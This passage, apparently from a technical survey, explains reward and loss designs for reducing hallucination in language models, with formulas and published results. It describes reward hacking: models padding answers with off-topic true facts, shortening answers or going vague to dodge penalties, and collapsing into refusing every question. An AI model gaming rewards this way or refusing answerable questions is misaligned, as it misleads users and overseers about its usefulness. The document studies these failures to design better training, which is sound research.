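$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Here x is the question, y_c the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training. Each fraction measures how much more or less probable an answer has become since training began. σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how quickly the loss flattens out as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

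At the start both fractions are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training doubles A's probability and halves C's. With β at 1, the value inside σ is log 4, σ returns 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22. The loss would fall just as far if A's probability didn't change and C's dropped to a quarter of its starting value, so DPO can lower its loss without making the better answer any more likely.

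The formula has no term for truth. The verifier only decides which answer is y_c, and an ordinary preference dataset would use whichever answer people preferred as y_c. An RLHF reward model would probably rank B first because it is the longest and most detailed. DPO also treats each answer as a whole, so making A more probable reinforces its three unsupported claims along with its nine supported ones.

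Results for this recipe vary widely. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, reran FactTune on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as a baseline for their own method. Average precision over three datasets rose only from 63.9% to 64.5%. A version that used SFT instead of DPO reached 65.3%, but its biographies contained 5.7 true claims on average, down from 17.6. Researchers often tune a rival's method less carefully than their own, so the original recipe may do better than this.

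Chen and colleagues got much larger gains from DPO with the same starting model. They first ran SFT on the most precise of ten sampled answers, which also taught the model to reason before answering. Over six benchmarks, average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9% after SFT and to 67.8% after DPO, and the number of supported claims per answer rose slightly, from 23.5 to 25.7. But despite the length rule, overall quality fell, and GPT-4o preferred the DPO model's answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

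### Repairing ordinary preference data

A developer who already has a large preference dataset can correct it instead of building a new one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of this approach called F-DPO. It starts with about 80,000 pairs from the Skywork corpus, in which people or judge models had picked the better answer. The paper illustrates how these choices can go wrong with a question about the capital of Australia, where a rater may prefer a confident sentence about Sydney, its largest and most iconic city, to the single word "Canberra".

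Chaduvula and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label every answer as factual or hallucinated, and swapped the preferred and rejected answers when only the rejected one was factual. They also had a language model write versions of correct answers with two or three subtle errors each. The final dataset had 45,000 pairs, including 20,000 in which the chosen answer was factual and the rejected one wasn't. In the rest, both answers had the same label, so the researchers kept the original preference.

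They also changed the loss. Let m be the difference between the two logarithms in the DPO formula, and let Δh be 1 for a pair that sets a factual answer against a hallucinated one and 0 for any other pair. The new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

Ordinary DPO pushes the two answers apart more weakly as m grows. With λ at 100, the value Chaduvula and colleagues recommend, the push on pairs that differ in factuality stays near its maximum until m gets close to 100, so these pairs dominate training.

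The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality on questions held out from the same dataset.

| | Starting model | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
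| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models less factual, which supports the claim that preference data can teach a model to hallucinate. F-DPO beat ordinary DPO on every model and beat the starting model on all but the smaller Gemma. On Qwen2.5-14B, swapping the labels alone cut the hallucination rate from 8.0% to 3.6%, and the new loss alone cut it to 3.2%.

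These figures probably overstate the gain, because the same model labeled the training data and graded the results, and it judged answers without retrieving evidence. The improvement almost disappears on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests, where most of the models already did well before training. Qwen3-8B had gained the most on the held-out questions, but on AlpacaEval its hallucination rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. The best independent evidence is TruthfulQA, which has fixed answers. Qwen2.5-14B chose the right answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

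### Labeling single sentences

KTO labels single answers instead of comparing pairs, so it can also work on pieces of an answer. Huang and Chen use this in FactAlign, which applies KTO to whole answers and, with twice the weight, to individual sentences. Each sentence counts as a continuation of the question and the sentences before it. Leaving out some constant weights, training maximizes

$$v = \begin{cases}\sigma\big(\beta\,(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the text is desirable}\\ \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if it is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

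where r is the logarithm of how much more probable the text has become since the start of training, and z₀ is a baseline that measures how far the model as a whole has drifted. Desirable sentences become more probable and undesirable ones less so.

Huang and Chen generated 30 questions on each of 38 topics, sampled answers from the model, and mixed the labeled results with UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. They repeated this for three rounds with new questions and samples each time. On the LongFact benchmark, with prompts that asked for as much detail as possible, they got these results:

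| | F1@100 | Factual precision | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B after SFT | 61.7 | 77.4% | 67 |
| with FactAlign | 86.5 | 79.6% | 135 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 66.9 | 74.4% | 82 |
| with FactAlign | 82.3 | 78.3% | 107 |
| Llama 3 8B Chat | 80.0 | 71.9% | 122 |
| with FactAlign | 87.3 | 78.5% | 133 |

Gemma's F1 score rose by 25 points mainly because its answers doubled in length. Judging by the averages, its false claims per answer also rose, from about 15 to about 28. Llama's improvement was more useful, since its false claims fell from about 34 to about 29 while its answers got slightly longer.

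The label for whole answers probably explains much of the extra length. An answer counts as desirable if its F1@100 exceeds 0.75, and Huang and Chen's recall formula counts false claims as well as true ones. An answer with 50 claims, all true, scores 0.67 and is undesirable, while one with 100 claims, 39 of them false, scores 0.76 and is desirable. The sentence labels discourage false claims by requiring support for every claim. Without these labels, precision after one round was 73.3% instead of 78.4%.

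Huang and Chen also trained Gemma on the general preference data alone, which shows the effect of ordinary preference training. The F1 score rose by seven points, which they interpret as evidence that human preferences already favor factual answers to some extent. But precision fell from 77.4% to 69.9%, so the score rose only because the model wrote more. Training on the factuality data alone was no better, since the model overfitted and often repeated itself.

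The three rounds also mattered. One round gave an F1 score of 77.1, and training longer on the same samples made the model worse because it had changed and the samples no longer resembled what it wrote, a problem that online training avoids.

### Rewards for each statement

Wen and colleagues compared FactTune with a method called Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination (RLFH). In RLFH, the model being trained splits each of its own answers into statements, compares them with Wikipedia passages, and labels each as correct, hedged but correct, vague (the evidence doesn't settle it), hedged but wrong, or wrong. It also rates how informative each statement is, from 1 to 5.

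The reward for truth depends on both ratings, so getting Varnesse's birth year wrong brings a larger penalty than getting a trivial detail wrong. The training program attaches this reward to the token where the statement ends. In the biography's opening sentence, the penalty for 1874 and the reward for "Belgian" fall on different words, so a PPO update can act on each separately. Each sentence also earns a bonus for informativeness, which grows by less with each added statement. Without this bonus, the model could avoid penalties by refusing most questions or answering very briefly. An RLHF reward model would typically give the entire biography one number, which doesn't show which words raised or lowered it.

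Wen and colleagues trained models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one article. Average precision on three datasets rose from 63.9% to 68.6% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 63.8% to 66.8% for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Qwen's biographies had fewer false claims (15.5, down from 23.1) but fewer true ones (17.5, down from 20.9), and it answered 59% of the biography requests, down from 73%.

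Most of the gain on Llama came from assigning rewards to smaller parts of the answer. Precision was 64.7% with one reward per answer, 66.9% with one per sentence and 68.6% with one per statement. Using the model as its own judge worked at least as well as using a fixed judge of similar size. Wen and colleagues warn that such a model could approve its own mistakes. The Wikipedia passages should limit this, though a small model may misread them.

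### Support, detail and relevance

For an answer with S supported claims out of T, FactGRPO's reward is

$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu\,B$$

where B is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set the weights of the last two terms. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The first term, support, is nearly the same as factual precision. Chen and colleagues added 1 to the denominator so that an answer with no claims doesn't cause a division by zero. This also favors longer answers. An answer with 8 of 10 claims supported scores 8/11, or 0.73, and one with 16 of 20 supported scores 16/21, or 0.76, although both have 80% precision. The effect is strongest for very short answers, since an answer with a single true claim scores only 0.5.

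This doesn't encourage wild guessing, because adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim's chance of being supported is higher than the current score. For the first answer, that means a new claim must be more than 73% likely to be supported. Under F1@K, the threshold can be half the current score.

The second term rewards detail, measured by the number of supported claims. Because the term is logarithmic, each extra claim raises the reward by less than the one before. With λ at 0.01, going from 8 supported claims to 16 adds 0.006 to the reward, and with λ at 0.1 it adds 0.06.

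The third term rewards relevance, because a model can earn the other two with true statements about something else. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, said details about his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. With μ at 0.1, the relevance bonus adds about as much to the reward as one more supported claim in an answer with ten.

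Chen and colleagues tested different combinations of the terms on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the resulting model's answers to the starting model's.

| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
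| Support and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Support and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The combination that scored best on both factuality measures, support and detail, also had the lowest preference rate. It would have been chosen if claim-level metrics were the only criterion. Chen and colleagues read its answers and found that general true statements with little connection to the question had inflated both scores.

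Chen and colleagues' main model is rewarded only for support and relevance, with the weight on detail set to zero. Its answers still contain 23% more supported claims than the starting model's. Chen and colleagues had expected a reward for precision to make answers shorter, but the number of supported claims rose even when they rewarded support alone. The extra 1 in the denominator may be part of the reason.

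FactGRPO and DPO had almost the same precision (68.1% and 67.8%), but GPT-4o preferred FactGRPO's answers to the starting model's 54.4% of the time, compared with 37.8% for DPO's. The two methods differed in reward as well as algorithm, because Chen and colleagues chose the DPO pairs by precision alone, without scoring relevance. Choosing the pairs for relevance too might have closed much of the gap. Amatya and colleagues later rebuilt both FactAlign and FactGRPO and found almost no significant improvement across the methods they tested, so the published gains may depend heavily on the setup.

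On the same benchmarks, GPT-4o was also used as a general judge of quality, and it preferred DeepSeek-R1's answers to DeepSeek-V3's 55% of the time. R1's answers had lower precision (44.7% against 55.0%) and fewer supported claims per answer (27.0 against 30.7). GPT-4o is only a stand-in for an RLHF reward model, but a reward model with similar preferences would have pushed a model trained with it towards less accurate answers.

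### All or nothing

A reward that gives partial credit leaves room for padding, because each true sentence can make up for a false one elsewhere. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a different team from the one behind FactGRPO, remove partial credit altogether. Their method is called binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR:

1. Before training, they select user requests that call for facts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. For each one, they search Google with the answer already in the dataset and save up to ten web pages. They discard requests with fewer than three pages.
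2. During training, the model writes several answers to a request, and a search program finds the eight passages in the saved pages that best match each answer.
3. Qwen3-32B reads the whole answer together with the passages and looks for contradictions.
4. The answer earns 1 if there are no contradictions and 0 if there is at least one.

GRPO then updates the model, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Because the verifier reads each answer once instead of checking claims separately, the process is two to four times faster than with a reward based on VeriScore.

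The Varnesse biography with the wrong birth year would earn 0, even if all its other claims were true. The unconfirmed claim about 3,000 specimens would not lower the reward, because no passage contradicts it. This makes the reward much more lenient than it sounds. In Song and colleagues' human labels, the evidence contradicted only 3% of claims. At that rate, an answer with 20 claims would have no contradictions about 54% of the time, so most groups of answers would contain some that earn 1 and some that earn 0. If the evidence had to support every claim, almost every answer of that length would earn 0, and GRPO would have little difference in reward to learn from.

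Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with several rewards. In the table, "LM judge" is a language model that rates overall quality from 0 to 10, and is the closest of these rewards to an RLHF reward model. "VeriScore" is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. The first row averages over two sets of long answers.

| | Starting model | DPO | LM judge | VeriScore | Binary RAR |
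|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims, long answers | 61.9% | 53.4% | 65.4% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended chat) | 54.7 | 53.0 | 55.0 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended chat) | 18.7 | 18.3 | 18.0 | 14.9 | 17.9 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 87.2 | 84.5 | 82.2 | 88.7 | 85.2 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 92.8 | 90.8 | 88.1 | 92.2 | 93.4 |
| Minerva (mathematics) | 80.7 | 82.1 | 77.7 | 79.0 | 82.3 |
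| HumanEval (code) | 83.5 | 86.7 | 83.8 | 83.4 | 86.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 67.4 | 67.8 | 66.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 |

Training Qwen3-8B with Binary RAR reduced its hallucination rate on long answers by 39.3%. The continuous VeriScore reward was about three points behind on this model and nine points behind on the smaller Qwen3-4B. The biggest difference was in open-ended chat, where VeriScore lowered Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points and Binary RAR lowered it by less than one. On Qwen3-4B, VeriScore lowered the score by only about three points. VeriScore did slightly better than Binary RAR at following checkable instructions. Neither reward had much effect on mathematics or code, which Chen, Asai and colleagues think is because the training questions had little in common with those tasks.

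The comparison is less clear-cut because the VeriScore baseline seems to have had no relevance bonus, and FactGRPO's experiments had already shown that quality drops without one. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training if any general benchmark score fell by more than 10%, which partly guaranteed that Binary RAR would preserve the model's skills. The VeriScore model's AlpacaEval score fell by more than twice that limit, so they may not have applied the rule to both methods in the same way.

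On biographies, Binary RAR cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. False claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5. This is much better than shortening answers at random, which would have removed true and false claims alike.

Further experiments suggest that judging the answer as a whole matters as much as the binary score. Quality still suffered when Chen, Asai and colleagues turned VeriScore into a binary reward with a threshold of 0.5. Rewarding the share of claims without a contradiction led the model to add true but less relevant statements. When the verifier rated whole answers from 0 to 10, the model learned which styles the verifier rated highly.

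Under binary RAR, a model can still exploit the reward by saying less. Padding can't push the reward above 1, and every additional claim adds another chance of a contradiction. At the 3% rate, an answer with five claims would earn the reward about 86% of the time, compared with 54% for one with 20. When the penalty for drifting was too weak, the model learned to write short, uninformative answers, but a stronger penalty restored the detail.

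A stricter version of the all-or-nothing reward shortened answers too. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a long answer a reward of 1 only if reference documents supported every claim. They subtracted up to 0.2 for a lack of detail and another 0.2 for formatting problems such as repetition. So that some answers would succeed, they based the questions to be answered from memory on facts that one of their models recalled in some but not all of eight attempts.

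On biographies, the share of correct claims from Qwen3-4B rose from 29% to 76%, while the number of claims fell from 16.6 to 8.0. The model also learned to refuse about 30% of the biography requests. On LongFact, where the starting model was already about 90% accurate, accuracy rose to 97% and the number of claims fell from 22.6 to 14.7. The shorter answers are unsurprising, since an answer can lose a full point for a single unsupported claim but only 0.2 for missing detail.

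Wang and colleagues also tested whether to check the model's reasoning as well as its answer. Checking every claim in the reasoning helped when the model had a document to work from but lowered accuracy on LongFact. They suspect that the verifier penalized tentative steps that the model later corrected. As a compromise, they had the model summarize its reasoning and checked only the summary.

### Vague, short and off-topic answers

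Each of these rewards determines how to score answers that contain nothing outright false but aren't very useful. The table applies three of the rewards to hypothetical answers to a request for a biography of Varnesse. The FactGRPO column shows only the support term, and the RLHF column is a guess at how a typical reward model would score the answers.

| Answer | RLHF reward model | FactGRPO, support | Binary RAR | F-DPO label |
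|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full biography, with 5 of 8 claims supported and a wrong birth year | High | 0.56 | 0 | Hallucinated |
| "Varnesse was a Belgian lichenologist." | Low | 0.67 | 1 | Hallucinated (incomplete) |
| "Varnesse was a scientist whose work shaped her field." | Middling | 0.50 | 1 | Hallucinated (vague) |
| The short answer, plus 18 true facts about lichens | Fairly high | 0.95 | 1 | Factual |

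F-DPO's labels are the strictest on vague answers. Chaduvula and colleagues instructed the judge to count an answer as hallucinated if it was vague, incomplete or impossible to verify. This stops the model from using vague answers to avoid errors, but "hallucinated" no longer means false, and a model may learn to prefer a specific guess to an honest general answer. In FactGRPO, statements that VeriScore can't check neither help nor hurt. Binary RAR gives a vague answer full marks because it contains nothing to contradict. Only RLFH has separate labels for hedged statements, so a developer could reward "probably born in the early 1870s" differently from a flat claim that Varnesse was born in 1871.

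The methods differ more in how they treat short answers. FactAlign's label for whole answers requires length even if the answer contains false claims, while Binary RAR favors brevity and relies on the drift penalty to keep answers from getting too short. FactGRPO is in between, although its support term gives 0 to a refusal with no claims, the same as an answer in which every claim is false. Binary RAR gives that refusal 1. The better method depends on the use, because someone planning an exhibition on Varnesse may want every lead, including doubtful ones, while someone writing a museum label about her needs two or three facts that are certain.

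The answer about lichens is the hardest case for a claim-level score because it ranks highest in the FactGRPO column. The 0.1 relevance bonus would raise the short answer's score only from 0.67 to 0.77, still far below the lichen answer's 0.95. The bonus presumably works in practice because a model's answers to the same question seldom differ this much, so a small difference in reward is enough to influence training. RLFH addresses the problem by rating how informative each statement is in relation to the question. Binary RAR doesn't measure relevance, but the 18 extra facts would not increase the reward.

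An RLHF reward model would handle two of these problems fairly well, because people notice when an answer is too short or changes the subject. It would tend to miss the wrong birth year. When Chen, Asai and colleagues gave their LM judge an answer with a factual error and then a corrected version, the judge's score rose by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. The more successful methods keep some of the ordinary preference signal, perhaps because it catches short and off-topic answers. FactAlign mixes in general preference data, FactGRPO has a judge compare each answer with a reference, and Binary RAR starts from a model that has already been through preference training and penalizes it for moving too far from that starting point.

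## Rewarding "I don't know" on short questions

Rewards for long answers vary in how much credit they give a refusal, from none to full marks. Short questions can be treated more exactly because a response to "When was Varnesse born?" is right, wrong or an abstention. A developer therefore needs only three rewards, and their sizes determine how sure a model should be before it answers.

### How sure is sure enough

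Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

points. That is more than the zero for abstaining only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ at 0, any guess is worth making. With λ at 1, a guess is worth making only if it has at least a 50% chance of being right, and that threshold rises to 75% with λ at 3 and 90% with λ at 9. The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it.

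Other reward scales reduce to this one, because adding the same amount to all three rewards doesn't change which option is best. KnowRL, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues rebuilt, gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Subtracting 1 from each gives +1, 0 and −2, so λ is 2 and answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the chance of being correct is above two thirds.

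Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric for benchmarks that uses the same formula in reverse. Each question states a confidence target t, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so a target of 75% means a penalty of 3 points. A model that gives 1871 a 60% chance of being Varnesse's birth year should answer if the target is 50% and abstain if it is 75%.

The choice of λ can also change which of two models scores higher. The table gives scores per 100 questions under four penalties, based on the SimpleQA results that OpenAI published for gpt-5-thinking-mini (22% right, 26% wrong) and o4-mini (24% right, 75% wrong).

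| Penalty λ | Bar for answering | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | 50% | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | 75% | −56 | −201 |
| 9 | 90% | −212 | −651 |

A small penalty for errors is enough to reverse the ranking. The two scores are equal when 22 − 26λ = 24 − 75λ, which gives a λ of about 0.04 and a bar of about 4%. OpenAI rounded the shares to whole percentages, so the true bar could be anywhere from about 2% to 6%. The bar is so low because o4-mini answered 51 more questions out of every 100 but got only 2 more right.

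Always answering "I don't know" would score 0, which beats o4-mini once the error penalty λ exceeds 0.32 and gpt-5-thinking-mini once λ exceeds 0.85. This comparison is slightly unfair to both models, because neither was told the penalty.

### Teaching refusals by example

The first attempts to train abstention used SFT. *Alignment for Honesty* and R-Tuning, both from late 2023, built training sets in which "I don't know" is the target answer to questions the model can't answer. The relabeling experiment by Gekhman and colleagues takes the same approach.

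Wei and colleagues rebuilt R-Tuning as a baseline for TruthRL. They sampled 256 answers to each training question, changed the target to "I don't know" if none was right, and then ran ordinary SFT. On Qwen 2.5 7B, this cut wrong answers from 61% to 11%, averaged over four sets of factual questions, but it also cut right answers from 23% to 10%. The refusals spread to mathematics, although the training questions were about facts. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the model got 83% right before R-Tuning. Afterward it got 2% right and abstained on 91%.

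The labels also go out of date, because they record what the model could answer before training, and training changes that. Wei and colleagues suspect that this is why adding the same labels to their reinforcement learning reward didn't help. The average truthfulness score (the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones) was 23.2 with the labels and 25.6 without them.

### TruthRL

TruthRL, which Wei and colleagues released in 2025 and presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, doesn't need such labels. It gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above 50%. GRPO estimates that chance from the group of answers the model has just sampled. An abstention scores above the group's average when the group has more wrong answers than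 right ones, and below it when the reverse is true. Training can therefore reinforce abstention even when the group contains a right answer, although Wei and colleagues describe any such group as discouraging it. This happens, for example, in a group with 1874, 1869, 1871 and "I don't know", where one of the dates is right.

They trained on questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark, and tested on CRAG and three sets not used in training. The table gives the averages when the model had no documents to consult. RFT is a version of R-Tuning that trains on the model's own reasoning, and RLKF is an earlier reinforcement learning method for teaching refusals.

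| | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen 2.5 7B: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| RFT | 31.7% | 56.8% | 11.5% | 23.8% | 48.4% | 27.8% |
| RLKF | 24.9% | 34.7% | 40.4% | 16.5% | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

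On Llama, TruthRL cut the share of wrong answers by about 33 points and the share of right answers by only one. On Qwen, it cut wrong answers by 48 points and right answers by four. R-Tuning cut Qwen's wrong answers slightly more than TruthRL did, but lost three times as many right ones.

A model that followed the 50% rule perfectly would be right on more than half of the questions it answered, however hard the set. Llama meets this standard on average, with 60% of its answers right. But on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps, only about a third of its answers were right, so it still guesses too often on hard questions, though far less than it did before.

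Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, using Llama on CRAG with retrieved documents. The last two columns of the table show the same results under two different penalties.

| Reward for abstaining | Bar for answering | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
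| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They concluded that a neutral reward gives the best balance. But their truthfulness score subtracts one point for each error, so the reward with a 50% bar should score highest. If the score subtracted three points, the reward with a 75% bar would score highest. A neutral reward is therefore not always best, and a developer should choose the reward based on how harmful a mistake would be.

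### KnowRL

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) combines a reward for refusing with a check on the model's reasoning. GPT-4o-mini splits the reasoning into claims and compares them with a store of reference knowledge. The total reward is the sum of the answer score (+2 if correct, +1 for a refusal, −1 if wrong), the fraction of claims the reference knowledge supports, and +1 or −1 for format.

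The claim check can change how confident the model must be for answering to earn more reward than refusing. If half of the claims in an attempted answer would be supported and a refusal would contain no claims, the attempt starts half a point ahead, and the required confidence drops from 67% to 50%.

Ren and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on 300 SimpleQA questions. Training reduced wrong answers from 78% to 58% and raised refusals from 20% to 41%. The model got about five questions right both before and after, so wrong answers fell only because it refused more often. With so few correct answers, it should refuse nearly every question under a two-thirds confidence threshold, but it still answered 59% of them, almost always wrongly.

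Most of the effect seems to come from the reward for refusing. Without the claim check, 61% of the SimpleQA answers were wrong, close to the 58% with it. On the Chinese version, 41% were wrong without the check and 58% with it, as one would expect if the check made the model more willing to answer when unsure. With the claim check but no reward for the answer, 81% of the SimpleQA answers were wrong. These are single runs on small samples, so the smaller differences may be noise.

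Ren and colleagues also changed the reward for refusing from +1 to −1, the same as for a wrong answer, so answering never scored worse than refusing, however unlikely the answer was to be right. The model refused more at first, apparently because of the penalty for errors. Later in training it went back to guessing and ended up with 79% wrong answers.

### One model for each penalty

*Honesty over Accuracy* tested how the size of the penalty affects what a model learns. Its method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model with the +1, 0 and −λ reward for each value of λ.

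The main experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which each inhabitant of an island either always lies or always tells the truth. With λ at 0, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ at 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. With λ at 10, more than 99% of the answers it gave were right, but it abstained on nearly all the harder puzzles.

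The results on competition mathematics, with Qwen3.5-4B, were similar but less clear. The model trained without a penalty got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. With λ at 1, it got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong, so it avoided almost half of the errors and lost only one point of right answers. With λ at 10, wrong answers fell to 2.75%, but right answers fell to about 63%. Raising λ from 1 to 10 removed about 25 points of right answers along with 3.5 points of wrong ones. Roughly 88% of the removed answers were right, just under the 91% accuracy above which answering is worthwhile at a λ of 10. The trade is therefore sensible for someone who considers an error ten times as bad as a right answer is good.

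Training a separate model for every penalty is impractical if the penalty changes from user to user. Training one model with the penalty λ stated in the prompt and varied during training, as one would to prepare it for the open rubric, worked poorly. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 points over the whole range, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. It also did slightly worse than a model trained with the average penalty of 3.6. So a developer can't yet rely on this kind of training to produce a model that adjusts how often it abstains to suit the penalty.

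The model may also answer a question it first abstained on if asked again, because it samples its answers. When the puzzle model trained with λ at 1 could try up to 64 times and stop at its first answer, its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, its right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and its wrong answers rose to about 7%. A user who keeps asking will therefore usually get an answer, but it will be somewhat less reliable than one given on the first try.

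### How training collapses into refusing everything

When *Honesty over Accuracy* raised λ to 20, the puzzle model learned to refuse everything. With λ at 10, it was refusing 97% of the easier puzzles after about 80 training steps, and its refusal rate on them didn't fall back to 10% until about step 300.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, a paper from August 2026, offer an explanation. They treat the decision to answer as a switch. The model answers with probability P, which depends on an internal number v. A large positive v means that it almost always answers, and a large negative v means that it almost always refuses. The reward pushes v up on questions worth answering and down on the others. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, a standard safeguard in reinforcement learning, pulls v back towards its original value v₀. The combined push on v for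 one question is

$$P(1-P)\,\big[(1+\lambda)\,q - \lambda - \beta\,(v - v_0)\big]$$

where q is the chance that the model's answer is right and β is the strength of the safeguard. The factor P(1 − P) multiplies both the reward and the safeguard. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Once a model almost always refuses, the reward hardly changes it, and neither does the safeguard that should bring it back.

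This would do little harm if the model could learn separately whether to answer each question, but it uses the same weights for all of them. In one of Che and colleagues' simulations, the model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. λ is 4.5, so answering beats refusing only when the chance of being right is above 82%. Answering an easy question gains 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The losses outweigh the gains, so the model learns to refuse both kinds more often, and the training pressure to answer the easy ones soon almost vanishes. The trained model answered no questions, even with a strong internal signal of which were easy, while the best policy would have answered about 47%.

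A developer could easily miss a collapse into always answering "I don't know", because the average reward rises from well below zero to zero, which looks like progress. The collapse happens only if answering every question would lose points on average, so a high penalty for wrong answers or a very hard set of questions makes it more likely.

GRPO adds another problem when it divides each reward by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose a group has three abstentions and one wrong year for Varnesse. With λ at 1, the wrong answer is 0.75 below the group's average and the spread is 0.43, so its adjusted score is −1.73. With λ at 9, the gap is 6.75 and the spread is 3.90, so the adjusted score is again −1.73. A correct answer in its place would get +1.73. When answers are rare, the size of the penalty therefore has no effect, and the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure,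 even if the developer set λ to require 90%. Versions of GRPO that skip the division, such as the one in *Honesty over Accuracy*, avoid this problem but can still collapse.

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. They restricted the model's first token to two choices, answer or refuse. On 500 separate questions from the easy group, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps, in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer those questions, it was still right about 95% of the time, so it hadn't forgotten the facts. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 100%. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly but largely recovered after about 6,000 steps.

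This seems to conflict with TruthRL, which increased abstention without losing many right answers. Che and colleagues point out that TruthRL uses a λ of 1, at which GRPO's division does no damage, and that its training data may not meet the condition for collapse. The second point is doubtful for the runs without documents, where the starting models scored below zero on CRAG (−4 for Llama and −17 for Qwen). If the training questions were about as hard as the test questions, answering everything would have lost points. A more likely reason may be that TruthRL's models refuse in their own words, while Che and colleagues tested only refusals that depend on a single first token.

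Their remedy is to stop treating abstention as something the model chooses during training. The model answers every question and also produces a confidence c between 0 and 1, and the developer applies the bar afterwards. The training reward is

$$\alpha\,Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

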